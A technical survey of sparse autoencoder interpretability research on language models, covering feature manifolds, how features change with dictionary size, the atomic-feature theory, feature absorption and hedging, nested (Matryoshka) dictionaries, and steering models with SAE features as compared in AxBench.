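Some concepts, such as temperature, age and time of year, vary continuously, and a network may represent their values along a curve or surface called a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such curves for ages, temperatures, days and colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations gradually from the average position of one value to that of another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output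 probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

An SAE can tile a curve, meaning it covers the curve with many features that each respond to a short stretch. The simplest case is a circle of radius 1, covered by m evenly spaced feature directions with only one active at a time. The best activation for a point at angle θ from the nearest direction is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where θ = π/m and the squared error is sin²(π/m).

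| Number of directions | Largest angle to the nearest direction | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.5 |
| 12 | 15° | 0.067 |
| 48 | 3.75° | 0.004 |

Once the number of directions m is large, doubling it cuts the worst error to about a quarter. Adding more always reduces the error, but no number of features is correct, because the circle has no separate parts. If two features could be active at once, four directions along the axes would reconstruct every point exactly.

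In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The SAEs tiled the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. Michaud and colleagues worried that SAEs might use most of a large dictionary to tile common manifolds and miss rarer concepts.

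They modelled this as a problem of dividing features among concepts. Suppose the i-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and its loss falls as n^−β when it is given n features. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If β is smaller, the number grows only as the dictionary size to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, where a single common manifold competed for features with ordinary one-direction concepts, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

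The best evidence against this worry comes from the same study. Points on a circle of fixed radius all have the same strength. When the strength instead varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features once they had about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

The simple encoder may explain this. Suppose a feature fires only on points within 15 degrees of its direction when their strength (the circle's radius) is 1. Its threshold is then cos 15°, or about 0.97. At strength 2, points up to 61 degrees away pass the same threshold, and at strength 0.5 no point does. A feature with a fixed threshold therefore can't select the same narrow range of angles at every strength. A TopK encoder might still be able to, because it compares features' scores with each other.

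Real language models seem to fall somewhere between these cases. Michaud's team looked for tiling in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and found few live features with almost identical directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs represent manifolds by a mixture of tiling and shared axes, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others several times. On artificial data, they found that a small group of features spanned each manifold best when about four features were active per input. When many more were active, redundant features fired together and each became less specific. Someone interpreting such features one at a time could easily miss the manifold they represent together.

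### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues looked for canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken into smaller parts. They first tested whether small dictionaries are complete. Using a method they call stitching, they moved individual features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations and measured the change in reconstruction error.

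If adding a feature to the smaller SAE lowers the error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked and is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and its reconstruction now includes it twice. Such a feature can still replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every possible swap would take too long, so a feature was instead classed as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was lowered to 0.4.

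The main experiments used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. The second-smallest SAE has 1,536 features, and 657 of them had no close match in the smallest. Adding these 657 features to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its most similar features in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE therefore misses some information entirely, rather than only blurring it.

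The features that were not novel came in groups. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, in which one feature in the smaller dictionary matched several in the larger one. In others, a single feature in the larger dictionary closely matched several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square".

To test whether large-dictionary features are combinations, the team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE was a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 directions, and the meta-SAE had to rebuild each one from a list of 2,304 more basic directions, using about four on average. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian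 cities.

Given descriptions of these parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the feature they came from out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features in an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse.

From these results, Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that features in large ones are often not basic, and that no single size gives a canonical set. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they tested how well a single feature could detect a known concept, the best size depended on the dataset.

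The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their features are combinations of simpler parts. The parts found by the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance among the features' decoder directions. Even when a direction can be written as a sum, the network may not build or use it as one. The experiments covered only two language models and did not include dictionaries as large as those for Claude.

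### The atomic theory

The most direct challenge to this conclusion is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). The paper assumes that a network has a definite list of underlying features, called atomic features. It works out what SAEs of different sizes should find if so, and tests those predictions.

Their theory describes each representation f(x) of an input x as

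f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where a₁ to a_M are fixed directions and z₁ to z_M are the strengths of the atomic features. The number of features M can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The main assumptions are:

- Strengths are never negative, and at most K features are active on any input.
- Combinations of up to 2K directions never cancel out or come close to it, so two different sparse combinations can't produce the same vector. The earlier example of three directions in a plane breaks this rule if two or more can be active.
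- Every set of K features occurs in many different proportions.

The first theorem states that any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reproduces every representation exactly must be this list in a different order. No dictionary, however large, can do this with fewer than K active features per input, and one with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active on some inputs.

This seems to rule out the "blue square" dictionary, which used more features so that fewer would be active. The third assumption explains the difference. One direction can represent "blue" and "square" together if their strengths are always equal, but not if the strengths vary independently, because their combinations then fill part of a plane. How far the theorem applies to a real network depends on how freely the strengths vary. The theorem also concerns exact reconstruction, which real SAEs do not achieve.

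The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. Such a dictionary recovers the most common atomic features if it uses the right sparsity level and its error is close enough to the lowest possible. As the dictionary grows, it recovers more atomic features, roughly in order of frequency.

The proof relies on each feature occurring with different features in different texts. Suppose two features are active at a time. To reconstruct texts about cats and tennis, the dictionary needs two directions that span the same plane as "cat" and "tennis". For texts about cats and France, it needs two that span the same plane as "cat" and "France". These planes share only the "cat" direction, so the dictionary has to contain something close to it. The argument fails if two features always occur together, but the theorem excludes that case.

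The guarantee is numerically weak. It covers only features whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the dictionary's size. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−1.6, a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 3.7 times as many features. SAEs recovered far more than this in the paper's simulations.

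A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. A large enough dictionary should have one feature that fires whenever the parent is present and others that fire for each child. Their directions may differ from the atomic ones, but they fire on the right inputs. The paper includes computer-checked versions of its theoretical results. It is still unknown whether real networks fit the assumptions.

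### Three tests on text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into one vector, which programs such as search engines can compare with the vectors of other texts. The team trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They increased the number of features active per vector with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

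The first prediction was that many features in small dictionaries would reappear in all larger ones. The team matched features one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their decoder directions. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6% of Gemini features and 69.4% of Nemotron features had a match in every larger dictionary. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. In the medium-sized and larger dictionaries, common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

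The recovery theorem assumes the same sparsity level at every dictionary size, so the team retrained some of the smaller SAEs with 128 active features as a control. The share of persistent features at size 4,096 fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. Most features still persisted, but the result of about 70% depends partly on giving smaller dictionaries fewer active features.

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share features. The team trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of components matched, and usually about 1%. The gap suggests that the feature matches do not simply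 reflect similarities between the collections. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they are at right angles to each other and change easily with the data.

The third prediction was that large dictionaries would contain both general and specific features. The team used three known hierarchies: words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological classification. For each category, they chose the feature that best identified it in one set of examples, then tested that feature on another set. They scored the feature with F1, which is high only if both specificity and sensitivity are high. At every level of all three hierarchies, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features had the highest average scores.

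Some parent features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in larger ones. The table shows this for the Gemini feature that best identified words starting with "a". Each figure is the feature's sensitivity on words that start with a particular pair of letters.

| Dictionary size | Active features | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
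| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those words instead. The largest dictionary had these narrow features as well as a general one for "a".

Peng's team explains feature splitting by comparing learned features to molecules made of atoms. Suppose a network has atomic features for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with room for only one feature learns a mixture of all three, which fires on every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn the three atomic features separately.

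But separate atoms also need two active features per pet instead of one, so the number of active features is a limit as well as dictionary size. When the team gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features too, the dip in the parent features disappeared. So "a" returns at large sizes mostly because more features can be active. This is evidence against the idea that size alone brings lost features back, but it supports the claim that too few active features cause splitting.

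### Comparing the two sets of results

Peng and colleagues have not directly refuted Leask's team, because the two groups measured different things under different conditions.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B | Two text-embedding models |
| Each vector represents | One token in context | A whole text |
| Active features per input | 35 to 44 at all sizes | 32 to 128, rising with size |
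| Question asked when matching | What does the smaller dictionary lack? | What do all larger dictionaries keep? |

The findings about completeness are compatible, because most features in a small dictionary can persist in a larger one even if most of the larger one's features are new. The 2,974 persistent features in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 would make up only about 2% of the dictionary of 131,072. The atomic theory itself implies that small dictionaries miss rare features, as Leask's team found.

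The main disagreement is about whether features in large dictionaries are basic, and the matching rule is too loose to settle it. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If the directions for "pet" and "cat" are at right angles, an equal mixture of them has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so "pet plus cat" would count as a match for "pet". Comparing activations has a similar weakness. If a rare feature fires on half of another's cases and never elsewhere, and both always fire with the same strength, their activations also have a correlation of about 0.7. A high match rate therefore shows that directions and firing patterns are fairly stable, but a stable feature could still be a mixture.

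Peng's team has some evidence that large dictionaries separate mixtures. Among Gemini features for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity between directions fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072, as we would expect if the features stopped sharing an "a" component. But the number of active features also doubled between these two dictionaries, so size may not be the cause. The team also analysed mixtures in smaller dictionaries by treating features in the largest one as atoms. This assumes that the largest dictionary's features are not themselves mixtures, which is still in dispute.

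Sparsity may reconcile these findings. The GPT-2 dictionaries had about 43 active features whether they contained 6,144 or 98,304 features, and their L1 penalty always favors less total activation. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so merging "blue" and "square" into one feature doesn't lower its loss if it has enough active features for both. If the atomic theory is right, Leask et al. may have found combinations because their large SAEs were too sparse. Dorrell's result that general and special features can't coexist also depends on the L1 penalty.

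This defence is hard to test because nobody knows the correct number of active features for a real network. If a large dictionary contains mixtures, a supporter of the theory can always say that the sparsity level was wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers can't check whether an SAE has found the true concepts unless they already have access to them. They can check whether repeated training gives the same features, which is necessary but not sufficient. In the Gemini dictionaries of 32,768 features, only 54.5% of features matched between training runs that differed just in their random start.

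Evidence from manifolds is also inconclusive. Peng and colleagues selected twelve month-related features from their largest Gemini dictionary and showed that the activations of these features alone reproduce the structure that dates form in the model's representations. They consider this consistent with separate atoms whose activations are correlated, but tiling would also produce twelve features spread around a circle.

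Two further experiments would test the disagreement more directly. One is to train a meta-SAE on the directions of the largest Gemini dictionary and see whether they still break down into simpler parts. The other is to retrain the large GPT-2 dictionaries with more active features and see whether the combinations disappear.

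## Why general features develop gaps

A general feature in a large dictionary can seem to have one clear meaning yet fail to activate on some cases that fit it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because a more specific feature takes over the general feature's share of the reconstruction in those cases. They studied it using spelling, where the right answer is known for every word.

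### Tracing a missed word

The team gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples of naming a word's first letter, followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations) on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. They then picked the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. For most letters, one or two features stood out.

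In every SAE, these features were on average worse detectors than the probes. They had high specificity but low sensitivity in very sparse SAEs, and the reverse in SAEs with many active features.

One SAE with about 16,000 features had a good "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. The feature did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature that responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", fired instead.

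Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" feature carried the spelling information by setting features to zero one at a time. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" feature lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5.

The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the team removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter from that small component, not from the rest of the feature.

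### Absorption rates

To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, the team automated the procedure:

1. Find the features that detect a letter. A second or third feature counts if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe gets right but on which all of these features are silent.
3. For each word, estimate which feature's removal would most reduce the score for the correct letter.
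4. Count the word as absorbed if that feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Average rates reached about 0.35. They were higher in dictionaries of about 65,000 features than in those of 16,000, and when fewer features were active. Chanin's team also found absorption in SAEs trained on small Llama and Qwen models, so it is not limited to Gemma.

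The measure probably misses many cases. It does not count a word if the main feature fires weakly, or if two specific features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token, so removing features at the original word has little effect. The measure may also count some words wrongly. The team set the thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has reported how often such errors occur. All the rates come from one spelling task.

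### Why a gap lowers the loss

Suppose a parent property, such as "starts with S", is present on 10% of inputs. A child property, such as "the word is *short*", is present on 2%, always together with the parent. The network represents them with two unit directions at right angles, p and c, each with strength 1. The input to the SAE is then p on 8% of inputs, p + c on 2%, and zero on the rest.

A dictionary can use p and c as its decoder directions, or it can keep p for the parent feature and give the child feature the direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length one.

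| Input | Share of inputs | Parent and child activations, separate features | Parent and child activations, with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 8% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| p + c | 2% | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Expected L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) | | 0.08 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.12 | 0.08 + 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.108 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is about 10% lower with the gap.

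A standard encoder can produce the gap without any biases. The parent feature's encoder weights are p − c. Their dot product is 1 with p and 1 − 1 = 0 with p + c, so the parent feature is off when the child property is present. The child feature's weights are √2 c, which give 0 on p and √2 on p + c.

Training can also reach this arrangement gradually. Let the parent's encoder weights be p − δc and the child's decoder direction be proportional to c + δp, with δ between 0 and 1. If the child's encoder weights are scaled to match, reconstruction stays perfect, and the total activation on p + c is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This total falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises, so each step towards the gap lowers the loss. Chanin's team proved a version of this in which the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one, and the extra length lowers the final penalty further, to 0.10.

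A TopK SAE can also benefit from a gap, because leaving the parent feature inactive frees one of the k places for another feature. In a test with 12 synthetic features, a BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of two active features developed the same gap.

Shi and colleagues note that the proof only compares dictionaries within one family, with directions at right angles, equal strengths, no biases and no limit on the length of decoder directions. It does not show that the best possible dictionary has gaps. Dorrell's theorem partly addresses this, since it covers every dictionary that is optimal under the L1 loss.

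When the data is less regular, the parent feature can weaken instead of switching off when the child property is present. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent feature still fired at 0.22 on an input where both properties had strength 1, but did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child property sometimes occurred without the parent, the parent feature fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. Checking only whether a feature is on or off would miss these partial failures.

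### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In splitting, narrower features divide the broad feature's cases by a rule that a person can state. One SAE in the spelling study had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a small l, and together they detected the letter much better than either did alone. In absorption, the broad feature remains but has exceptions that a person wouldn't expect from its label.

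*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for the reverse outcome, in which concepts such as "apple" and "pear" merge into a single "fruit" direction.

A dictionary that is too small has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named hedging. If the dictionary has room for only one of two correlated properties, the feature for that property mixes in part of the other.

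| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which properties have features | Both | Only one |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Required relation | One property occurs (almost) only with the other | Any correlation |
| Gets worse with | A larger dictionary | A smaller dictionary |

The parent and child above show how hedging works. Suppose the dictionary has one feature, whose activation is the dot product of the input with its direction. If this direction is exactly p, the child's part of the input is lost and the expected squared error is 0.02. Tilting the direction by an angle θ towards c changes the error to

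0.08 sin² θ + 0.02 (1 − sin 2θ)

This reaches its minimum of 0.015 at about 13 degrees. The best single feature therefore contains nearly a quarter as much of the child direction as of the parent direction. The hedging study found about the same proportion when it trained a one-feature SAE on a parent and child with the same relative frequencies. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never occurs alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the feature fire more often. If two properties tend not to occur together, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other's direction.

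To look for hedging in language models, the study added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. For comparison, it trained an unextended copy on the same text. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, their decoder directions should lose those parts. Absorption should not cause this change, because it alters the parent feature's encoder weights but not its decoder direction.

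On Gemma 2 2B, the old features lost far more in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer than in larger ones, but some loss remained even at 65,536. In one case, the researchers added a single feature, which came to fire on style sheet links in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

Choosing a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse. Shi and colleagues note that networks themselves sometimes merge correlated properties, in which case a mixed feature could be an accurate description of the network rather than a mistake.

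### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, introduced by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It orders its features and trains several nested dictionaries at once. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, the main part of the loss is

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where m runs over a short list of sizes. The early features have to reconstruct every input without help from the later ones, which encourages them to be general.

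In the earlier example, suppose the parent feature belongs to a small inner dictionary and the child feature only to the full one. If the parent doesn't fire on p + c, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. This happens on 2% of inputs, so the gap adds 0.02 to the expected loss. It also reduces the total L1 penalty across the two dictionaries by about 0.032λ. With λ = 0.1, the added error is about six times the reduction in the penalty.

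Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, using five nested sizes starting at 2,048. The table compares one of them with a BatchTopK SAE at an average of 40 active features.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but they greatly reduced the gaps with only a small loss of accuracy. The improvement also appears outside the spelling task. In a small model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" and "Sue" when the dictionary grew from 300 to 1,000 features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a separate feature for each name, but its general feature for female names did not have these gaps.

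But the inner dictionaries are small, which makes them prone to hedging. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues suggest giving these dictionaries less weight in the loss, because hedging adds some of the child direction to the parent's encoder weights while absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with one parent and three children, the two effects almost cancelled when the inner dictionary had a weight of 0.25. On Gemma 2 2B, with five nested sizes, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one worked best on most measures. No single weight works for every parent and child, though, and higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

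Partial absorption may be harder to remove. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found that in Matryoshka SAEs trained on image models, strong child activations still tended to weaken the parent's activation.

### Making the child depend on the parent

Matryoshka training discourages gaps but doesn't specify which features are parents of which others. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each feature either a parent from an earlier layer of the dictionary or no parent. A feature with a parent can fire only if the parent also fires. The loss also trains each layer, together with those before it, to reconstruct the input.

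This rule prevents a child from completely replacing its assigned parent, since silencing the parent would silence the child too. Gaps can still form, though, because a "short" feature with no parent, or with an unrelated one, could absorb "starts with S", and a child can still fire when its parent fires very weakly. How well the design works therefore has to be tested.

The team trained dictionaries of about 24,000 features on GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and they reconstructed the activations better. Their main drawback is that many features are dead, since a child feature whose parent seldom fires gets little training. The method periodically moves dead children to parents that fire more often, which helps but does not solve the problem.

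Firing together is also weak evidence that two features are parent and child. In one Tree SAE, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so a simple overlap test would make the political feature a child of the time feature. Cao and colleagues therefore also check whether both decoder directions align with a probe for the child's concept. Tree SAEs had many more pairs that passed, but their training loss encourages this alignment, so the comparison favours them.

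Standard losses are computed separately for each input, so *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency between inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

Most of these comparisons rely on the first-letter measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of common SAE tests, did not evaluate that measure. Shi and colleagues point out that nested training imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the features does not show that the network has one. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that allowing more features to be active can also bring general features back, without an imposed hierarchy.

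### Using one feature as a detector

In the worked example, the parent feature has perfect specificity and 80% sensitivity, but it misses every input with the child property. A "harmful request" detector with such a gap might never flag one type of fraud.

In this derivation, the saving in the penalty is about 0.59 times the child's frequency, so the pressure to form gaps should be greatest for common special cases. A very rare case is also less likely to have its own feature that could absorb the general one.

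Even the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues may miss a gap if the generated text resembles the cases the feature already covers. A better test starts from an independent list of cases and checks each type of case separately.

Adding the absorbing features to the alarm can restore the missing cases, but someone has to find those features first, and there may be many. With labelled examples, a linear probe is simpler, and it was more accurate in the spelling experiments. Without labels, the parent's decoder direction may still help. In the worked example, the dot product of p with the full reconstruction is 1 on every input that has the parent property, even when the parent feature is inactive. In a real network, overlapping directions would add noise to this measurement.

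## Steering a model with a feature

Steering means setting or adding to a feature's activation while the network runs. Its effect depends on the feature's decoder direction, while detection depends on the encoder weights, so a feature can detect a concept well but steer poorly, or the reverse.

Absorption leaves the parent feature's decoder direction unchanged, so steering with a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short" might still push the model towards words that start with S. The child feature's direction contains part of the parent's, so increasing the "short" feature might also make other words that start with S more likely.

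### Setting a feature's activation

An SAE splits an activation vector x into its reconstruction x̂ and an error, x − x̂. To give feature i the activation c instead of its natural value f_i(x), we replace the term f_i(x)d_i in the reconstruction with c d_i and then add the error back. The result is

x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

The rest of the network then runs on x′. Researchers call this clamping. Keeping the error matters because x̂ is an imperfect reconstruction of x, so passing on x̂ instead would change the output even without steering.

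Ablation is the special case c = 0, which subtracts f_i(x)d_i and changes nothing where the feature is off. A simpler kind of steering adds a fixed vector αd_i to every token, regardless of how active the feature is. The table compares the three edits for a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), on one token where its activation is 2 and another where it is 0.

| Edit | Token with x = (5, 2) and activation 2 | Token with x = (1, 3) and activation 0 |
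|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | x + 8d = (9.8, 8.4) | x + 10d = (7, 11) |
| Ablate | x − 2d = (3.8, 0.4) | (1, 3), unchanged |
| Add 10d | x + 10d = (11, 10) | x + 10d = (7, 11) |

Clamping a feature to a value c gives every token the same amount of the feature, while adding c times the feature's direction preserves the differences between tokens. The two methods have nearly the same effect when c is much larger than the feature's natural activations.

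Each of these edits affects more than one concept, because feature directions overlap. If another feature's encoder weights have a dot product of 0.1 with d, adding 8d raises that feature's score by 0.8, which may be enough to activate it.

### Early demonstrations

Bricken and colleagues prompted their one-layer model with the numbers 1 to 10, a sequence with an obvious continuation. When they held the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead. Ablating the feature on real Arabic text made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and improved its predictions only for punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The ablation is better evidence of what the feature normally does, because it removes an activation that the network produced itself.

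Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet to multiples of their highest natural values. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With the "errors in code" feature at three times its maximum, it invented an error message for a correct program. With the same feature at minus five times its maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. Another feature fired on functions that add numbers. When the team clamped it to five times its maximum, the model said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 and that the function returns a sum.

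Templeton's team labeled the features by looking only at text that activates them, then steered with those features on prompts that did not activate them. The effects still matched the labels, which is evidence that these directions play a meaningful role in the model's computation.

These demonstrations are weak evidence about typical features, because both teams picked examples with clear meanings. If only one feature in a thousand steered cleanly, a dictionary with 12 million live features would still contain 12,000 good demonstrations. Setting a feature to ten times its natural maximum also shows what its direction can do to the model, but not what it does in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues tried steering with directions built from a few positive and negative examples, and these mostly failed where features had worked. However, they did not rigorously compare features with other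 steering methods.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench*. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, both instruction-tuned. The concepts were automatically generated labels of existing SAE features, so each concept had a corresponding feature.

For each concept, the model answered 10 ordinary instructions while the team steered it at 14 strengths. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" scores 0. The team used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to score the steering at that strength.

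The table shows average results. Detection is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
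| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is the simplest method that beat the SAE. It averages the activations on 72 examples with the concept, subtracts the average on 72 examples without it, and steers with the result. On individual concepts, it won only about 59% of the comparisons with the SAE, counting ties as half. Several other supervised methods steered worse than the SAE.

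Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was also one of the worst methods for steering, despite being one of the best at detecting concepts. Poor concept detection alone therefore can't explain the poor steering scores.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the result to the labels. Automated labels tend to describe particular tokens rather than broader themes, and a feature's score doesn't reflect successful steering towards anything its label leaves out.

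### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench steered with many of the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to tokens in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely to come next.

To tell them apart, the team first multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token scores. The feature should promote the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Its input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among these 20.

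The output score requires an intervention. The team gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raised the feature strongly. They then took the highest-ranked token from the feature's list and calculated

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. A feature that makes one of its tokens the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, scores about 0.8.

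One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It fired on the word "primary", and its list consisted of spellings of that word. Raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing "primary" itself. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of variants of "hair". At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it wrote only "hair".

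Arad and colleagues measured both scores for 100 random features in each layer. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored high on both. One of these few had "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses". So even these features may promote what usually follows a word rather than the word itself.

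Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 improved the AxBench results for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, filtered features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a twofold to threefold improvement, but that figure compares its filtered results with AxBench's original numbers. In the team's own experiment, filtering improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. About three quarters of the total gain in layer 31 was present before any filtering, which Arad and colleagues suggest may be due to differences in the sampled instructions or unstable ratings from the judge.

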